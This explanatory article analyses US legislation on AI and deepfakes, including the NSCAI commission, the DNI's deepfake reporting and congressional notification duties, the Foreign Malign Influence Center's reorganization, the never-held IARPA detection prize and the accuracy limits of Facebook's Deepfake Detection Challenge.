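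Congress put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the FY2021 NDAA, former commission spokesperson Tara Rigler said in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. They included testing recruits for computational thinking, training personnel offices to develop AI talent, and funding AI research outside defense. The count comes from a former member of the commission's staff and treats an optional committee the same as a funded program. The adoption rate was still high for an advisory body's first full year of proposals, and the ready-made legislative text probably helped.

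NSCAI released its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* in October 2020, the month the commission would have ended without its extension. The report covers research ties between government, industry and universities, and the use of AI in national security missions. In its final report of March 2021, which is more than 700 pages long, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. It urged DoD to be ready to use AI throughout its operations by 2025, and asked Congress to double federal spending on nondefense AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

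### Objections to the commission

The final report's position on autonomous weapons drew strong criticism. The commission opposed a global ban and supported weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, provided that a human commander had authorized their use and they complied with international law. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and campaigner against such weapons, warned that the report would encourage their spread. The commission replied that no one could reliably verify a ban and that Russia and China would probably not honor one. This is a serious argument against relying on a treaty, but it does not address Sharkey's worry about proliferation, since American investment would give other countries another reason to build the same weapons.

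Critics also objected to the commission's secrecy. It met in private at first, although its members included Safra Catz, the head of Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. All three companies stood to gain if the government bought more computing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued in 2019 for access to the commission's records and meetings.

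Government lawyers replied that the commission was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. Federal judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument in December 2019. The lawyers then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, which must hold open meetings. McFadden ruled in June 2020 that the commission was both. The commission held public meetings from July 2020 on and approved its final report at one of them. Because of section 1735, the ruling applied to more than a year of the commission's work instead of about four months.

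## The deepfake report, the duty to notify Congress and the detection prize

The report and notices required by section 5709 and the detection prize in section 5724 use the same legal definition of a deepfake, which is broader than everyday usage in some ways and narrower in others.

### What counts as a deepfake

Section 5724 defines "machine-manipulated media" as video, images or audio generated or substantially modified with machine learning in order to falsely depict events, to falsely depict what a person said or did, or to depict people who do not exist. The section is now a note in the U.S. Code under *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*.

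The definition depends on the technique as much as the falsehood. A genuine video slowed down with ordinary editing software so that a politician sounds drunk is misleading, but it falls outside the definition. An AI-made parody probably falls inside it, even if labeled, because the definition does not mention an intent to deceive.

Section 5709 separately defines "machine-generated text" as text generated with machine learning to resemble natural writing. The text does not have to be false, so an accurate article about a Senate race that a foreign state broadcaster drafts with a chatbot qualifies. Few such articles existed in 2019, but the definition now covers a large amount of routine writing. The detection prize covers only media, not text.

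Section 5709 also mentions generative adversarial networks, a leading method of making deepfakes at the time. One neural network, the generator, produces fake images while another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Detection is difficult partly because a forger can use a good detector to train a better generator. Congress defined these networks a year later in the *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), where it correctly predicted that other techniques would produce similar fakes. The 2019 definitions refer to machine learning in general, so they also cover fakes made with those techniques.

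### The report on foreign deepfakes

The DNI's report was due to the congressional intelligence committees on 17 June 2020, less than five months before a presidential election. According to the U.S. Code, it had to cover:

- the technical capabilities of foreign governments, their affiliates and foreign individuals, including how well China and Russia could make and detect deepfakes;
- how foreign actors were using deepfakes and machine-generated text against the United States, or could do so;
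- technologies to deter, detect and attribute foreign deepfakes, with their drawbacks and any privacy concerns;
- which intelligence offices were responsible for the subject, or should be;
- the agencies' detection tools and research, including IARPA's;
- whether the agencies needed more legal authority, money or specialists.

An annex had to identify the parts of the Chinese and Russian governments that had supported deepfake research or distribution, and describe the companies, universities and other organizations that had played a meaningful part. Including these organizations made sense because much of the underlying research is open and civilian. For example, an intelligence service could adopt a face-swapping method that a university laboratory had published for film studios to use.

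The agencies also had to state how quickly they could determine whether a recording was fake, how confident they were in the answer, and how both might decline as deepfakes became more numerous and realistic. Speed is crucial in an election because an agency that takes three weeks to identify a fake may not be able to warn people until after the vote.

No public copy of the report has surfaced, and there is no official confirmation that the committees received it. Section 5709 required an unclassified report with an optional classified annex, but did not require anyone to publish it. Rob Miller, a member of the public, requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act, along with any updates and notifications. The correspondence, Miller's *Deepfakes*, is on the public records site MuckRock. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had until 9 January 2023 to respond.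 It told Miller that about 575 cases were ahead of his, and later estimated that it would need 120 to 180 days. The request was still open in September 2025. The backlog could explain the delay whether or not the report exists.

The original section also required the DNI to send the committees any significant updates each year. Congress repealed that requirement in the FY2023 NDAA on 23 December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The committees lost these scheduled updates just as the technology was about to change faster than at any time since 2019. Some other reports cover part of the same subject. For example, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) modifies annual reports on the Chinese Communist Party's influence operations in the United States.

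### When the DNI must notify Congress

The repeal did not affect the duty to notify Congress of individual cases, and that duty was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026. The DNI must notify the intelligence committees each time the DNI determines that two conditions are met. First, there is credible information that a foreign entity has tried, is trying or will try to use machine-manipulated media or machine-generated text aimed at US elections or domestic political processes. Second, the campaign can be attributed to a foreign government, an entity affiliated with one, or a foreign individual.

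The statute joins the two conditions with "and," so the duty applies only when both are met. WilmerHale's 2019 summary instead presents attribution as the trigger for a further notice, which would make the duty much broader than it is.

Suppose that a week before a Senate election, an anonymous account posts a recording in which a candidate seems to admit taking a bribe. Government analysts conclude that the recording is AI-generated, but the DNI does not yet have to notify Congress, because nobody knows who made it. Investigators then trace the upload to a rented server in Eastern Europe. The DNI still has no duty to notify, since an American could have rented the server. Two months later, after the election, an intercepted message shows that a Russian intelligence officer ordered the recording, and the DNI must then notify the committees.

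The result changes with the facts:

| What the DNI has established | Duty to notify? |
|---|---|
| AI-made recording, author unknown | No |
| AI-made recording by an American with no foreign backing | No |
| Recording that a foreign intelligence service spliced together without AI | No |
| AI-made recording by a foreign intelligence service | Yes |
| AI-made recording by a foreign citizen acting alone | Yes |
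| Credible plan by a foreign government to release an AI-made recording next week | Yes |

Requiring attribution is sensible because without it, the DNI might have to monitor and report on Americans' political speech, which is not an intelligence agency's job. But the requirement can delay the notice, because attributing a fake can take much longer than detecting it. The section does not set a deadline for the notice or require the DNI to tell voters, the candidate or the website carrying the recording. The notices go to the intelligence committees, so the public cannot tell how many there have been.

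### What officials have told the public

Intelligence officials have discussed the problem publicly in general terms. Their 2024 worldwide threat assessment included deepfakes among the threats to the United States, according to HSToday. That September, ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center warned that Russia, China and Iran were using AI to improve and speed up parts of their disinformation operations.

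In *U.S. Agencies Warn Against Deepfake Influence as Election Nears*, Colman summarized the methods described in the warning, which included getting prominent Americans to repost deepfakes as genuine and publishing them through fake accounts and websites that imitated news outlets. Colman runs Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, and so has a commercial interest in the threat. The methods are still informative because each uses people's existing trust in a person or outlet to give the deepfake an audience, without which even a perfect fake would do little harm.

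Section 5322 of the FY2020 act created the center that issued the warning. It was originally called the Foreign Malign Influence Response Center, but Congress dropped "Response" in 2022. It brings together analysts from across the intelligence community and by law has access to all US government intelligence on hostile foreign influence. It is supposed to be the government's main organization for analyzing that intelligence and must report to Congress at least once a year.

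In August 2025, DNI Tulsi Gabbard announced a reorganization that would cut ODNI's workforce by more than 40%. Landay reported for Reuters that the reorganization eliminated the center. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, officials called the center "redundant" and said other parts of the government would take over its core functions. In a fact sheet, ODNI described the change as "refocusing" those functions.

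The choice of word matters because the law does not let the DNI close the center yet. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Malign Influence Center*, unchanged in April 2026, allows the DNI to terminate it only after 31 December 2028, and the DNI must first show Congress that other offices can and will do its work. The FY2026 NDAA, passed four months after Gabbard's announcement, has a section ending ODNI's Office of Engagement but none ending this center. In 2026 ODNI still listed the center as "refocused" and put the saving at no less than $7 million a year, about 1% of what it claimed for the whole reorganization.

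The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *What Just Happened* objected that Gabbard had dismantled the last federal organization dedicated to tracking foreign interference. The administration had already shut down related units at the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Justice Department that year. Congress may lose little if other offices have taken over the analysis. But the duty to notify depends on someone connecting a fake recording with intelligence about who made it, and this is harder when the analysts work in separate agencies.

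Section 5323 allowed the DNI to help an independent nonprofit set up a Social Media Data and Threat Analysis Center, where companies and outside researchers could study foreign influence networks together. The FY2021 NDAA required the DNI to do so by 1 June 2021. The center was to publish its findings every quarter and send Congress an unclassified report 90 days before each federal general election, covering trends in the use of deepfakes among other things. The U.S. Code lets the DNI spend up to $30 million on the center from intelligence funds for fiscal years 2021 and 2022.

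### The detection prize

The section 5724 prize, which IARPA must run on the DNI's behalf, can reward research, development or commercialization of technology that automatically detects deepfakes. The awards may total up to $5 million, with no minimum. The idea came from the House intelligence committee's bill, where it was section 706, according to Bill Sponsor. Section 5723 sets up an almost identical prize for 5G wireless technology.

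Military leaders wanted better detection because they worried about a fake video of a national security leader giving orders that the leader never gave, according to C4ISRNET's *A new $5M competition to help the Pentagon detect deepfakes* (2019). Federal agencies had already held more than 840 prize competitions since 2010 and offered over $280 million, according to a government estimate quoted by Biometric Update. The average was about $330,000 per competition, so a $5 million deepfake prize would have been unusually large.

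Section 5724 limits what IARPA may award, but it does not appropriate any money or identify existing funds, as section 5323 does for the social media center. The general law on federal prizes requires an agency to have the prize money available before it announces a contest, so IARPA had to find the money in its own budget, persuade Congress to appropriate it, or attract outside donors. Some coverage nevertheless treated the money as already available, including ExecutiveGov's *IARPA Gets Funding for 5G, Disinformation Tech R&D Competitions*, which reported that the act had "earmarked" $10 million for the two prizes.

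No public record shows that IARPA ever held the deepfake competition. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Appendices for the Implementation of Federal Prize and Citizen Science Authority* (2024) lists federal prizes for fiscal years 2021 and 2022, the first two full years after the act, and includes neither of IARPA's two prizes. This omission isn't conclusive, because the list covers only two years and agencies report voluntarily, as the office acknowledges in the main report. Still, IARPA would have had little reason to keep a contest quiet, since potential entrants need to hear about it.

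Lack of money may not be the whole explanation. CSET's *How Prize Competitions Enable AI Innovation* describes a 2020 contest in which the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, offered just $20,000 for software to review license agreements and got three usable products. IARPA could have tried a small deepfake contest too. But the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) points out that prizes have less predictable results than grants or contracts, and much depends on the size of the award, the rules and who owns the resulting technology. An agency used to funding research directly might reasonably have preferred to keep doing so.

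Other agencies did hold contests. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission recognized four organizations for ways to tell human voices from AI-generated ones, according to MPR News' *The government announced winners of a contest* (2024). One winner, OriginStory, uses sensors to detect a speaker's breathing, motion and heartbeat. This can show that a new recording comes from a living person, but it would not help with an anonymous recording like the one in the Senate example. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, DoD's counterpart to IARPA, also announced a series of open challenges on detecting AI-generated images, ExecutiveGov reported.

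### How well detectors work

Facebook was running a similar competition when Congress passed the act. It had announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge in September 2019 with Microsoft, several universities and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. The contest opened on 11 December 2019, nine days before Trump signed the NDAA, with 115,000 videos for training detectors and $1 million in prizes. According to Meta AI, more than 3,500 paid actors appeared in the contest's videos.

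More than 2,000 people took part and submitted over 35,000 models, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook detection challenge winners spot deepfakes with 82% accuracy*. The best model was right 82.56% of the time on the public videos. Facebook also tested the entries on videos that participants had never seen. The winner was right only about 65% of the time on those, according to Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge*. Guessing would be right about half the time on an even mix of real and fake videos.

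The gap suggests that the models had partly learned quirks of the public videos instead of general signs of forgery. For example, a detector may learn that one face-swapping program blurs the jawline, and then fail on videos made with a program that does not.

Such a detector would be even less useful on a social network than its 65% accuracy suggests, because most videos there are genuine. Suppose it checks 10,000 videos, of which 100 are deepfakes, and classifies 65% of each kind correctly. It finds 65 of the deepfakes but also flags 3,465 real videos, so only about one flag in 54 is correct. A detector with 95% accuracy would still flag 495 real videos along with 95 deepfakes. False alarms can also do political damage, because a candidate caught on a genuine recording could cite a false alarm as proof that the recording was forged.

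Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, argued that an imperfect detector could still deter less skilled forgers (Kahn, 2020, *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*). That argument is plausible for pranksters using a standard app, but not for a foreign intelligence service, which can test its fakes against available detectors before releasing them.

The intelligence agencies may have benefited from the contest anyway. IQT Labs, part of the nonprofit that invests in technology for them, planned to combine its own entry with the top five in a platform called FakeFinder, according to its *Deepfake Detection Challenge Pt. II*.

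Forgeries and detectors have both changed a great deal since 2020, so Facebook's figures do not measure current accuracy. In October 2025, The Cipher Brief (2025) called detection "far from perfect" but noted that the field was adapting to new threats. It also recommended examining how a suspicious video spreads, which can help show whether it is authentic. This approach suits section 5709 better than analyzing pixels alone, because the accounts that first share a video may also point to its author. In January 2025, *Fighting Fakes and Liars' Dividends* (Cooke, 2025) was still calling for a national research effort on ways to authenticate digital content.

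### Should Congress have regulated deepfakes instead?

The deepfake sections do not prohibit anything, which is an obvious criticism of them. Some states had gone further by the end of 2019. Texas made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in jail, to create a deceptive deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election with intent to harm a candidate or influence the result. California let candidates sue over some unlabeled election deepfakes. Leis (2025) argued in *Addressing the Role of Deepfake Technology in Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* that gaps in federal AI policy still made interference too easy, and proposed disclosure rules and bans on certain deceptive content.

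The Texas law also shows the risk of legislating early. It covers only video, so it would not prohibit the fake audio recording in the Senate example. Its criminal penalties would also do little to deter an intelligence officer in Moscow, outside the reach of American courts. Rules for social media companies would have more effect on foreign deepfakes, since the companies do business in the United States and control what spreads on their platforms. But these rules would also affect Americans' political speech, which the Constitution strongly protects. In 2019 Congress had good reason to find out what foreign governments could do, and how reliably anyone could detect it, before deciding what to require of the companies.

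That argument depends on someone collecting the evidence and using it. In the follow-up law of December 2020, Congress again chose research, directing the National Science Foundation to fund work on detecting fakes and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support research on measurements and standards. Two years later Congress ended the DNI's annual updates. Leis's 2025 proposals include foreign influence reports from social media companies and investment in detection. The social media center in section 5323 was meant to analyze much of the same information, and the prize competition, which was never held, was supposed to encourage investment in detection.
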